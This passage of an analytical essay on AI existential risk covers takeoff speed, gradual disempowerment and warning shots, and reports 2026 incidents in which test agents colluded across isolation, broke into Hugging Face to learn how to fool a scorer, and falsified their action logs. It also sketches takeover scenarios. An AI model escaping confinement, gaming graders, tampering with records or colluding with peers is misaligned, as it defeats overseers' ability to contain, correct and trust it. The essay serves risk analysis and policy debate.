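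The incidents of 2026 support both sides. People discovered that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and the agents did not gain lasting power. But further cases kept emerging for weeks afterwards. Kapoor and Narayanan mention agents that had used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions, and others that had attacked a software repository. Schmidt was right that people would notice, but they may notice late, and they might have less time with a more capable system.

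### Routes to extinction that need no takeover

Even a proof that AI could never seize power would not rule out its causing extinction. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies the ways AI might lead to the death of all or almost all humans. Andrew Critch is an AI researcher at Berkeley. Jacob Tsimerman is a mathematician who, as Gowers recounts, announced just after receiving a Fields Medal in 2026 that he would give up mathematical research to work on AI safety.

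Their classification begins by asking whether anyone intended to kill. If so, it asks whether the intention belonged to a state, another institution, a small group of individuals or an AI. An attack meant to kill only some people counts as intentional if it ends up killing nearly everyone. A case that fits several categories goes into the first one it matches, so the five categories cover every possibility without overlapping. Critch and Tsimerman tell a story for each:

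- **Unintentional.** Robots win legal rights, do almost all the work and become most of the voters and consumers. Farmland becomes more profitable under solar panels, and people who can't compete for food starve.
- **States.** Governments program fleets of drones to retaliate automatically if an enemy crosses certain lines. One violation sets off another until the war kills almost everyone.
- **Institutions.** Robotics companies grow powerful enough to fight their own governments. One releases a deadly pathogen, hoping to use its private vaccine as a bargaining chip.
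- **Individuals.** People who want humanity to die out use realistic simulations to rehearse an attack until they and their AI systems have removed its flaws.
- **AI.** A system that runs social media bribes and frightens an employee into stealing the code of a more capable AI. Together they take over the internet, win a war with the help of human allies, and eventually harvest the survivors for materials.

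The story about robots is the hardest to explain for people who think intelligence is not power. In it, no machine has to break out or defeat an army, because people give their power away through elections, laws and markets. Slow institutions would delay this, but they could also make it hard to reverse. In both this story and the one about drones, people have many chances to stop the machines but don't use them. In the drone story, leaders could in principle call the machines off, but they fear looking weak.

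Even in the story about AI, the two systems gain power partly because a substantial minority of people choose to support them, not through intelligence alone. They keep the survivors entertained and comfortable until robots can run the economy, and then kill them. This is how an AI might deal with the dependence that Richards and colleagues describe.

These stories give a conceivable example of each category but don't show that any of them is likely. Critch and Tsimerman present them as possibilities to avoid and give no probabilities. Each story requires many things to go wrong in turn, and some of the steps are doubtful. For example, a simulation good enough to remove every flaw from a worldwide attack would have to predict how billions of people and their governments would respond. In the stories, robots are commonplace from 2027 and dominate the workforce soon after 2030. This timetable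 assumes the rapid adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor dispute.

The classification is useful mainly because it shows how much an estimate can leave out. Carlsmith's figure covers only misaligned AI that seeks power, so it excludes a war between states that use obedient drones. Critch and Tsimerman consider only killing, so they leave out a takeover that permanently disempowers people but lets them live. Consider a critic who puts the chance of extinction by a hostile AI at 0.2% but gives each of the other four categories a 1% chance. The categories do not overlap, so the total is 4.2%. The critic could be right that AI will almost certainly never take over, but ruling out a takeover entirely would remove less than a twentieth of the total risk.

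## Whether slow takeoff lowers the risk

Many critics expect AI to improve gradually and take this as a reason to worry less. Many people who are worried about AI have come to agree that progress will be gradual. Whether this should lower their estimates of the risk depends on what they mean by "slow" and how dangerous they think a slow takeoff would be.

### Measuring the speed of takeoff

According to the research group AI Impacts, Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defined a slow takeoff as lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A takeoff of a few years, which most people now call slow, would be moderate on Bostrom's scale. *Redefining Fast Takeoff* recounts Bostrom's argument that a slow takeoff should be reasonably safe because humanity would have time to coordinate and to solve alignment. That argument was about decades, so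 it is much less reassuring to someone who expects takeoff to last three years.

Measuring takeoff in this way also requires people to agree on when AI reached human level, which is hard when the same system can prove famous theorems and fail at routine office work. Paul Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) proposes a test based on economic statistics instead. Under this test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At the usual growth rate of about 3% a year, output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling it in four years would take growth of 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would mean far faster growth than any in economic history.

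AI could also improve steadily without passing this test. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that AI might have little effect on the economy until just before it transforms everything. A reply to the post, evidently by Christiano, uses a simple model in which total output is the sum of human and AI output. The table illustrates this model, with human output growing by 3% a year and AI output tripling every year.

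| Year | Human output | AI output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89 | 1 | 90 |
| 1 | 92 | 4 | 95 |
| 2 | 94 | 11 | 105 |
| 3 | 97 | 33 | 130 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 5 | 103 | 300 | 403 |

Output more than doubles over the first four years and doubles again in the fifth, so this takeoff only just counts as slow. If AI output grew tenfold every year, total output would double in a single year once AI produced only about a ninth of it, and no four-year doubling would come first. People and AI may also produce more together than separately, in which case growth would pick up sooner and takeoff would be slower.

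The reply raises the chance of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50%, but almost all of this is for cases close to the boundary between slow and fast. It gives less than 10% to a sudden leap of the kind MIRI has in mind. So a forecaster can switch from predicting a slow takeoff to a fast one without expecting a very different future.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, measures takeoff by what AI could do, whether or not employers use it. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes his forecast that AI will go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. The review compares this to Mount Everest, which has a continuous slope that you still wouldn't want to ski down.

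A slow takeoff can also come early. Suppose that in one future AI transforms the economy over four years and reaches superintelligence in 2030, while in another it stays fairly weak until a sudden leap to superintelligence in 2045. The slow takeoff gets there 15 years earlier. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* suggests that smooth progress may tend to bring superintelligence sooner. One reason is that useful early systems attract investment and help with research. Someone who grants that takeoff will be slow may therefore have to raise their estimate for the timelines premise.

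### Why slower progress should be safer

Christiano expects a slow takeoff because it is usually easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. He therefore expects somebody to build a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI first, and that version would already change the world a great deal. People who expect a fast takeoff often reply that humans achieved far more than chimpanzees after what looks like a modest change in the brain. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting for the ability to do science, whereas companies try to make every model as useful as they can.

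If he is right, the first AI capable of defeating today's world would face people who already had AI nearly as good. Suppose the leading company is six months ahead of its rivals. If AI capability doubles every year, the leader's system is about 1.4 times as capable as theirs. If it doubles every two weeks, it doubles 13 times in six months, and the leader's system is about 8,000 times as capable. Nobody has a unit for capability that would make these ratios precise, but the same lead is clearly much more dangerous when progress is fast.

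A slow takeoff also gives people more time to use weaker AI for safety research, as MacAskill hopes they will, and to notice problems while they are small, including through warning shots. Governments would have more time to pass laws and negotiate treaties.

### How people could waste the extra time

Competition may use up much of the time a slow takeoff provides. A company that is three months ahead can pause for only three months before losing its lead, even if takeoff lasts a decade. In September 2026, OpenAI described how AI was speeding up its research. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned at the same time of growing dangers and called for mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown by companies. OpenAI could slow down alone, so his appeal to the whole industry suggests that competition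 makes slowing down hard even for people who want to.

The length of a takeoff also matters less than how much safety work people do before each advance in capability. If AI made capabilities research three times as fast and safety research twice as fast, each new level of capability would arrive after only two thirds as much safety work as before. A long takeoff helps most if companies put a good share of their AI labour into safety, but its length doesn't guarantee that they will.

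Yudkowsky and Soares would add that researchers may learn little about strong systems by testing weak ones. A slow takeoff reduces this problem. If companies release a new model every three months, a three-year takeoff gives them about a dozen models to study on the way to superintelligence, whereas a three-month takeoff might give them only one. In the slower takeoff, the last safe model would be much more like the first dangerous one, though it would still be unable to defeat humanity.

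### Losing control without a takeover

People might also lose control of the world in a slow takeoff without any AI trying to seize it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. People steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy. Economies and governments also need people to work, pay taxes and fight. It is easy to overlook how much this second reason matters, because no society has ever been able to do without people.

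In the United States, wages have made up around 60% of national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. If AI did most work better and more cheaply, most income would no longer go to workers. They would have less to spend, so companies would have less reason to make what workers want. A company that kept people in charge of its decisions would lose business to faster rivals that didn't. People might also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would give companies even more reason to replace them.

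Governments would have less reason to keep citizens educated and content if they could raise most of their money by taxing AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to states funded by oil, which tend to be less responsive to their people. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that alienates its army may fall, but neither protection would remain if machines did the policing and fighting.

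The state could replace lost wages by taxing AI and paying everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to lobby against such taxes. In the milder outcome, people would live comfortably but have little say over what happens. In the worse one, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until they could no longer afford to live.

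Every AI system in this story could be doing what its owner asked, so Carlsmith's estimate does not include this danger. Someone who is sure that ordinary training will make AI safe still has to consider it. Like the danger in Critch and Tsimerman's story about robots, it also does not depend on intelligence bringing power.

One weakness of these scenarios is that the process would be slow and visible, and people could still vote when it began. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique, notes that the scenarios assume technological progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose influence. Mass unemployment might instead lead voters to restrict AI. Kulveit and colleagues answer that a country that restricted AI could fall behind others, and that restrictions would probably be mostly stopgaps. They also say that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

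Norway grew rich from oil and remained a democracy, which suggests that good institutions can outlast some of the incentives that support them. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its army, courts and hospitals. An AI that really served its user might also warn them that they were losing influence and help them organise. Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that the incentives would work against people, but a weaker one that people would not resist before their loss of influence became permanent.

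### What granting a slow takeoff does to an estimate

Suppose someone gives a fast takeoff a 30% chance, and puts the risk of existential catastrophe at 50% if takeoff is fast and 10% if it is slow. Their total is the average of the two risks, weighted by how likely each kind of takeoff is:

0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.22

If they become certain that takeoff will be slow, their estimate falls from 22% to 10%. If they had put the risk in a slow takeoff at 40%, they would have started at 43%, and granting a slow takeoff would lower that only to 40%. In general, if *f* is the chance of a fast takeoff, the estimate falls by

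*f* × (risk if fast − risk if slow)

The following table uses made-up figures to show how much the result can vary.

| Chance of fast takeoff | Risk if fast | Risk if slow | Total | Total after granting slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 10% | 22% | 10% |
| 30% | 50% | 40% | 43% | 40% |
| 30% | 50% | 60% | 57% | 60% |
| 5% | 50% | 10% | 12% | 10% |

Conceding that takeoff will be slow raises the risk estimate of anyone who thinks slow takeoffs are more dangerous than fast ones, as in the third row. That view could be reasonable if a sudden crisis would unite governments but a gradual one would not. The concession barely changes the estimate of someone who already expected a slow takeoff, as in the last row.

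Gradual disempowerment alone could account for the difference between a 10% and a 40% risk in a slow takeoff. If there is a 10% chance that AI seizes power, and a one in three chance that people gradually lose control if it doesn't, the combined risk is 40%. But people who survived a fast takeoff might face the same one in three chance of gradually losing control, which would raise the risk in a fast takeoff from 50% to 67%. The overall risk across both scenarios would then be 48%, and granting a slow takeoff would lower it by 8 points, to 40%.

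Published estimates rarely separate the risks of fast and slow takeoff, but two figures in Andrew Critch's *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024) come close to doing so. Critch gave a 35% chance that humanity would lose control of one of the first few AGI systems and die out as a result. He gave an additional 50% chance that people would gradually cede control of the Earth to AGI and die out from pollution, exhausted resources, war or some combination. He expected the last people to die between 2040 and 2050 in most of these gradual cases.

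The two figures add up to 85%. Ruling out an early loss of control would lower the total only to 77%, not to 50%, if the futures spared faced the same danger from the gradual route as the others. In Critch's estimate, 65 of every hundred futures avoid an early loss of control, and 50 of those 65, or 77%, end in extinction by the gradual route. Critch was describing routes to extinction, not speeds of takeoff, so this is only a rough guide to what a slow takeoff would mean for his estimate. But it shows that a concession about one danger may lower the total risk only slightly if people who escape that danger then face another.

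### How fast AI is progressing

Until recently, the evidence mostly favoured smooth progress. The best scores on Epoch AI's combined scale had risen steadily, with no jump that would suggest a sudden takeoff. But Claude Fable 5.2 scored above that trend in November 2026, and the same month a report by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, suggested that progress had sped up.

METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, looking at internal data and interviewing staff, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). It estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Their combined test score had been rising by about 15 points a year and was now rising by about 29. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. If so, AI was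 making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

This is the most direct evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development, but it is far from conclusive. Estimates of the new pace range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how hard the tests are assumed to be. The scores also come mostly from tasks with easily checked answers, so they may overstate progress. METR thought that growth in computing power could not explain the change, but the public version of its report omits the supporting evidence.

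OpenAI's figures show that agents' success on longer research tasks has doubled since March, but also that their performance is very uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). OpenAI said humans were "still central to AI development".

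This unevenness slows progress now but could make it speed up abruptly later. If AI did half of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go only twice as fast. At 80% it would go five times as fast, and at 95%, 20 times. Steady gains in what AI can do could therefore have modest effects for years, then a very large one when AI took over the last few tasks.

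Forethought, the research organisation where MacAskill works, studies whether AI could cause an intelligence explosion mainly by improving software. Better algorithms can run on existing chips, so this progress would not have to wait for new factories. It might still have to wait for experiments, which need computing power however many AI researchers a company has. Data could also be an obstacle, since today's AI needs a great deal of it, and collecting millions of step-by-step examples of every job could take years or decades. A Forethought article looks for strong bottlenecks like these but concludes that they probably would not stop an intelligence explosion from accelerating.

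METR's report strongly influenced some forecasters. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario *AI 2027*, a figure they later revised to about 75%. In that scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence within a year. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that if METR was right, AI was already speeding up research as much as the scenario had predicted it would five months later. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Before the report, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this only a 50% chance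 of happening before 2029.

Such a rapid change might fail Christiano's test of a slow takeoff. If the economy grew by 3% a year for three years, it would have to grow by 83% in the fourth to complete a four-year doubling, which is already close to doubling in one year. But if businesses were slow to adopt the new systems, output might still double over four years before it doubled in one. The takeoff would then count as slow even though AI had surpassed human researchers years earlier.

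Christiano is now much more alarmed about the near future. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano predicts very rapid progress, with a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. This warning doesn't give a probability of takeover, and it is compatible with his expectation of smooth progress.

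Someone might put the risk at 50% in a fast takeoff and 10% in a slow one. If this evidence raised their chance of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%, their total risk would rise from 22% to 30%. If they instead put the risk in a slow takeoff at 40%, their total would rise only from 43% to 45%. They might also need to raise the risk they assign to a slow takeoff, because one that lasts two years gives people much less time than one that lasts ten.

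## Whether warning shots lower the risk

Many people who accept that AI could become dangerous expect a frightening but survivable failure to come first and convince everyone to take the danger seriously. The blogger whose estimate was 2.6%, for example, assumed a 60% chance that a near-miss would lead people to shut down AI development.

Four things have to happen for a warning shot to prevent a catastrophe. An incident has to occur while people can still correct the problem. They have to recognise it as a sign of misalignment, rather than an ordinary fault or carelessness. They have to respond strongly, and their response has to address the real danger. If each step has a 70% chance given the steps before it, the chance of all four is about 24%. To reach the blogger's 60%, the steps would have to average about 88%.

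### Whether a warning would come in time

Optimists think a dangerous AI would probably try and fail before any AI was able to succeed. AI abilities are uneven, so a system might be good enough at hacking to attempt an escape but too poor at planning to get away with it. Companies also replace their models every few months, so a model with aims of its own might have to act early or not at all. The first systems to try would tend to be those that most overestimated their chances.

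In his exchange with Soares, *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith adds that people sometimes react very strongly to small accidents, and gives Chernobyl and Three Mile Island as examples. Nobody was hurt at Three Mile Island in 1979, but Cappelen and colleagues note that nobody in the United States has built a nuclear power plant from scratch since. They also say the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships. Carlsmith imagines a rogue AI that crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people before governments stop it by turning off the internet. He thinks this could lead to bans on research, and to countries threatening to bomb each other's largest computing centres.

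Soares agreed that such a disaster might be enough, but thought it very unlikely. An AI has to be quite capable to do a trillion dollars of damage, and he thinks one only slightly more capable could kill everyone. If so, only AI within a narrow range of ability could cause a disaster that was both enormous and correctable. A million hours of work by six-year-olds might be useless for a task that a million hours of work by fourteen-year-olds would complete. If AI improved that much in a weekend, it could pass through this range before anything went wrong.

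Carlsmith's 40% for disempowerment implies that 60% of trillion-dollar failures would stop short of a takeover. That share falls to 5% with Soares's estimate of 95% for the same step, and rises to 95% with the superforecasters' estimate of 5%. Carlsmith was sympathetic to Soares's point and said he had been thinking of revising his figures to link the two premises more closely.

How long AI takes to cross the band matters more than the band's width. Suppose that AI in the band causes an average of one huge but correctable disaster a year, at random times. The chance of at least one such disaster is then 86% if AI takes two years to cross the band, but 8% if it takes a month. Someone who grants that takeoff will be slow should therefore expect more warnings.

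Soares's argument applies only to enormous disasters, and a warning could do much less harm. But he and Yudkowsky doubt that less harmful warnings would be clear enough. In *Will there be warning shots?*, a page written in August 2025 for their book's online supplement, they wrote that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. AI models had already lied, cheated and tried to escape in laboratory tests, and the world had responded with what they called "a collective shrug". They expected each slightly worse incident to seem like old news.

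### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a program using one particular flaw. The test's designers estimated that 30% to 40% of the programs could not be broken into that way. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the agents did next. It was written by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist.

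OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Many had been given impossible tasks. They formed teams to find ways to cheat, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours, the agents had already worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of the tasks. But the agents believed that an automated scorer would read the records of their work and fail them for using the wrong method. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, and not, as early reports suggested, to find answers to the test. OpenAI was not using a scorer of that kind, and the agents could have got full marks by handing in their answers.

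The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but over 90% of the 533 agents using the message board at the time joined in, partly because they were inclined to help their peers. Some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others.

At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained false entries. All the false entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests. Whenever the agents gave a reason for tampering, they said it was to fool the automated scorer, not people. But people use the same records to investigate incidents, so an agent could use the same methods to deceive them.

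The investigation had serious limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They could not rule out that it had misled them, and they could not question the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents. They did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

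OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, a blog post from August, Anthropic found three cases in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems, and Meta soon reported a case too. By September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide what they did, but judged the behaviour misaligned because they had dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real.

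### Whether the agents were misaligned or poorly confined

Some experts saw the attack on Hugging Face mainly as a failure of security. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has audited systems of the kind used in nuclear power plants. Such plants often physically disconnect their most important computers from the internet. Khlaaf says the environment of OpenAI's agents was never truly sealed, because they could reach a service for downloading software. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, drew a more worrying lesson, asking what we should expect of much more powerful models if OpenAI could not contain these.

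Weak confinement let the agents get out, but it doesn't explain why they tried. They had been told to use only the specified flaw, and they put enormous effort into getting around that rule. That makes them misaligned, but it is much less clear whether their behavior shows that alignment is hard.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research warned against that conclusion soon after the incident. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* quotes his suspicion that OpenAI had given some of the models no alignment training at all, in which case their behaviour could not show that such training fails. He was also unsure whether the training would have helped. Wijk and colleagues' report partly addresses his suspicion. About 5% of the agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public, although for the test OpenAI had switched off the model's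 safeguards against hacking. The main model's training is still unclear, because OpenAI removed some details about it from the published report.

The test may also have encouraged cheating, because an agent given an impossible task could pass only by breaking the rules. If companies train AI on tasks with the same defect, they are teaching it that cheating works when honest effort fails. Better tasks might fix this, but if they did, it would mean that developers had been training AI to misbehave without realising it.

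A contributor to *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* proposes a strict standard for an adequate warning: the AI must subvert security in a way "really only described by the model being misaligned and attempting to escape". The July attack does not quite meet this standard, because the agents can also be described as cheating at a test. Some alternative description will usually be available, so people may disagree about whether an incident is a warning shot or a minor bug. A commenter under *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, who called a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation" when making this point about an earlier chatbot.

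The economist Tyler Cowen apparently thought the limited damage should make people less worried. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, compares this to feeling light rain at the edge of a hurricane and deciding that hurricanes are mild. The comparison is only partly fair, because we know hurricanes are worse nearer the centre, whereas people disagree about how much more dangerous AI will become. But AI is certainly becoming more capable, so the harm done by these agents is a poor guide to the harm later ones could do.

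### What people did in response

OpenAI had an earlier warning of its own. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents took full control of an internal software service on June 26, and were already using it to leave each other messages. An outage on July 4 led to a security investigation. OpenAI paused some tests, replaced the service and let its experiments restart on July 7. By the next day agents were using the new service to communicate. OpenAI had responded within days, but it had fixed one weakness without removing the agents' reasons for looking for another. An employee told Booth that "it's impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do".

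The public had also received warnings, and *What Makes a Warning Shot?* lists several that attracted little lasting attention. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state group had used its Claude model to automate 80% to 90% of the work in several successful cyberattacks. That winter, someone used Claude and ChatGPT to help break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. Anthropic had also disclosed escapes by one of its models in April, deep in a 244-page document. The post suggests that people paid attention in July partly because the companies themselves said the incidents mattered.

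If that is right, recognition depends on companies choosing to disclose incidents. New York and California require large AI companies to report only safety incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Booth reports that neither state's law required OpenAI to disclose the attack. Hugging Face announced the break-in five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility.

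The news drew a substantial reaction. A week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Some of them may have been planning the letter before the attack. Soares thought the response was too little, too late.

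On August 3, the leaders of a House subcommittee on cybersecurity asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for a briefing, and fifteen Republican state attorneys general told the company to preserve its data. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a ban on superintelligence. The companies' proposals became more specific in the autumn. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called for laws that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. He also proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026).

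Much less had changed. Altman said OpenAI had paused training after the attack, but didn't say for how long or for which models. The company also took the main model involved out of use. In September the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). But four months after the attack, Amodei was still asking for mandatory outside testing. By then OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was much better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol.

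The response also has to address the right problem. In its letter, the House subcommittee questioned the "rigor with which OpenAI secures and monitors its testing environments". Better security would help with the next escape, but would not make AI less inclined to attempt one. Hugging Face's chief executive asked for $100 million, partly to build cyber defences using AI models, including freely available ones. METR's proposal comes closer to addressing the cause. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents and, for the worst ones, to find out what the AI's motives were and how training produced them. The investigation of the July attack covered the AI's motives but not how training produced them.

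Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI companies unfavourably with NASA, which lost three astronauts in the Apollo 1 fire of 1967. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft, so they could trace the probable cause to particular wires and change the design. When an AI misbehaves, its developers usually retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without knowing exactly what caused it. A company could therefore respond energetically to every warning and still not learn what it needed to know.

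### Using accidents to win a ban

COVID is the pessimists' favourite example of a wasted warning. Soares called it a ten-trillion-dollar warning shot about pandemics, and pointed out that it had not even led to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous. Only a few academics wanted that research to continue, whereas enormous businesses want AI to advance. *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Soares, 2022) draws the same lesson about governments. Carlsmith found the example "fairly compelling", but the reaction to nuclear accidents is a counterexample. That reaction was strong, though not necessarily wise, since countries that built fewer nuclear plants often burned more coal instead.

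Cappelen and colleagues argue that an accident could lead to a ban on more powerful AI only if it were large, clearly caused by AI, and hard to prevent from happening again by adjusting the system. The larger an accident is, the more likely it is to lead to a ban, but the less likely it is to happen. The following figures are made up to illustrate this.

| Accident | Chance that it happens | Chance that it leads to a ban | Chance of both |
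|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 90% | 2% | 1.8% |
| Large | 20% | 20% | 4.0% |
| Enormous | 2% | 80% | 1.6% |

The July attack was small by this standard. AI clearly caused it, but people could easily blame OpenAI's security instead of AI in general. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a post that agrees with MIRI about the danger, sets out eight tests for an effective warning shot, and the attack passes several of them. It was sudden, surprised many people, and came while there was still time to act. But it did not disrupt anyone's daily life, unlike the 2021 cyberattack on an American fuel pipeline, which caused shortages and panic buying. Governments also had no well-developed policy ready to adopt, and "Pacing the Frontier" asked for help to develop one.

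The post also warns that a much worse disaster might not be a more effective warning. If someone used AI to create a pandemic, investigators might never establish that AI was involved, and people might want more AI to help develop vaccines. Critics of AI would probably find it easier to draw lessons from a clumsy attack on a website.

Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety measure stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody is alarmed enough to halt AI development, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the same measure and destroys humanity. In this scenario, preventing the first accident removed the best chance of preventing the second. They therefore recommend that some safety work go into "accident leveraging", which means making any accident more likely to lead to a ban. People who find this convincing may prefer laws that make companies pay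 for the damage their AI does over laws that require a licence in advance, because licensing would prevent more of the accidents. They should also hold the whole industry responsible, rather than a few reckless companies.

This does not mean that people should let accidents happen. Cappelen and colleagues accept that an accident does direct harm and may barely change the chance of a ban. They also say a near-miss might be enough, which suggests that it would be better to publicise the accidents that safety measures prevent. In their example, everyone could have learned in 2030 how close the city came to destruction. The political response to an accident is also hard to predict. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that the United States responded to the September 11 attacks partly by invading Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. They take this as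 a reason to have a good plan ready, but it is also a reason to doubt that a frightened government would choose the right plan.

### Why the same incident reassured some people and alarmed others

According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the letter "Pacing the Frontier" raised Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate of humanity's chance of survival by a single-digit number of percentage points, because it made an international agreement to slow down more likely. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, agreed with Kokotajlo. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving with an agreement and a 30% chance without one. If the letter made an agreement ten percentage points more likely, the overall chance of survival would rise by five points.

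*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* describes a shift in the other direction. Its author, who works for an organisation focused on AI safety, had put their p(doom) at 5% to 15%, largely on instinct, and had laughed at the idea of an AI deciding to escape during a test. After the July attack, they came to see a serious loss of control as the "default path" unless society responds. They still think people will probably leave that path, so their new view does not imply a risk above 50%. But they had been counting on society to react over five or ten years, and now think it may have only six months to two years.

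After the incidents, the blogger whose estimate rose from 3.4% to 17% in a year was more hopeful that people could identify and stop a dangerous AI, because problems now seemed likely to emerge gradually and officials were paying attention. The blogger put the chance of doing so at 30%. But they were less hopeful that clever AI would turn out to be good, because the agents had knowingly done wrong. Before adjusting for other people's opinions, the blogger raised their estimate of the risk from 37.5% to 42.2%.

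A warning shot gives evidence about AI and about people, and the two can push an estimate in opposite directions. As an illustration, suppose that someone sees a 40% chance that AI will be dangerously misaligned and, if it is, an 80% chance that people will respond inadequately. The risk is then 32%. An incident follows that is three times as likely to happen if the danger is real. By Bayes' rule, the chance of dangerous misalignment rises to

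(0.4 × 3) / (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1) ≈ 0.67

If the reaction is encouraging enough to lower the chance of an inadequate response from 80% to 50%, the new risk is 0.67 × 0.50, or about 33%, so the two large changes almost cancel out. For the risk to fall, the chance of an inadequate response would have to drop below 48%. If nobody reacted and that chance stayed at 80%, the risk would rise to 53%.

The same evidence affects people's estimates differently depending on their initial estimates. The table below repeats the calculation for three people who agree about how strong the evidence is and how much the response has improved.

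| Chance of dangerous misalignment before | Chance after | Risk before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 4% | 7% |
| 40% | 67% | 32% | 33% |
| 95% | 98% | 76% | 49% |

The person who began at 95% already expected AI to behave like this, so what they learned from the incident was mostly good news about people. The person who began at 5% had been relying on AI to behave well. This may be why Kokotajlo was encouraged while someone who had laughed at the idea of an escape became frightened, even if they agree about what happened in July.

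The result also depends on the dispute about confinement. Someone who blames the attack on poor security and a badly designed test might think it was just as likely whether or not AI will be dangerously misaligned. Their 40% probability of dangerous misalignment would then stay the same, and the same improvement in the response would cut the risk from 32% to 20%.

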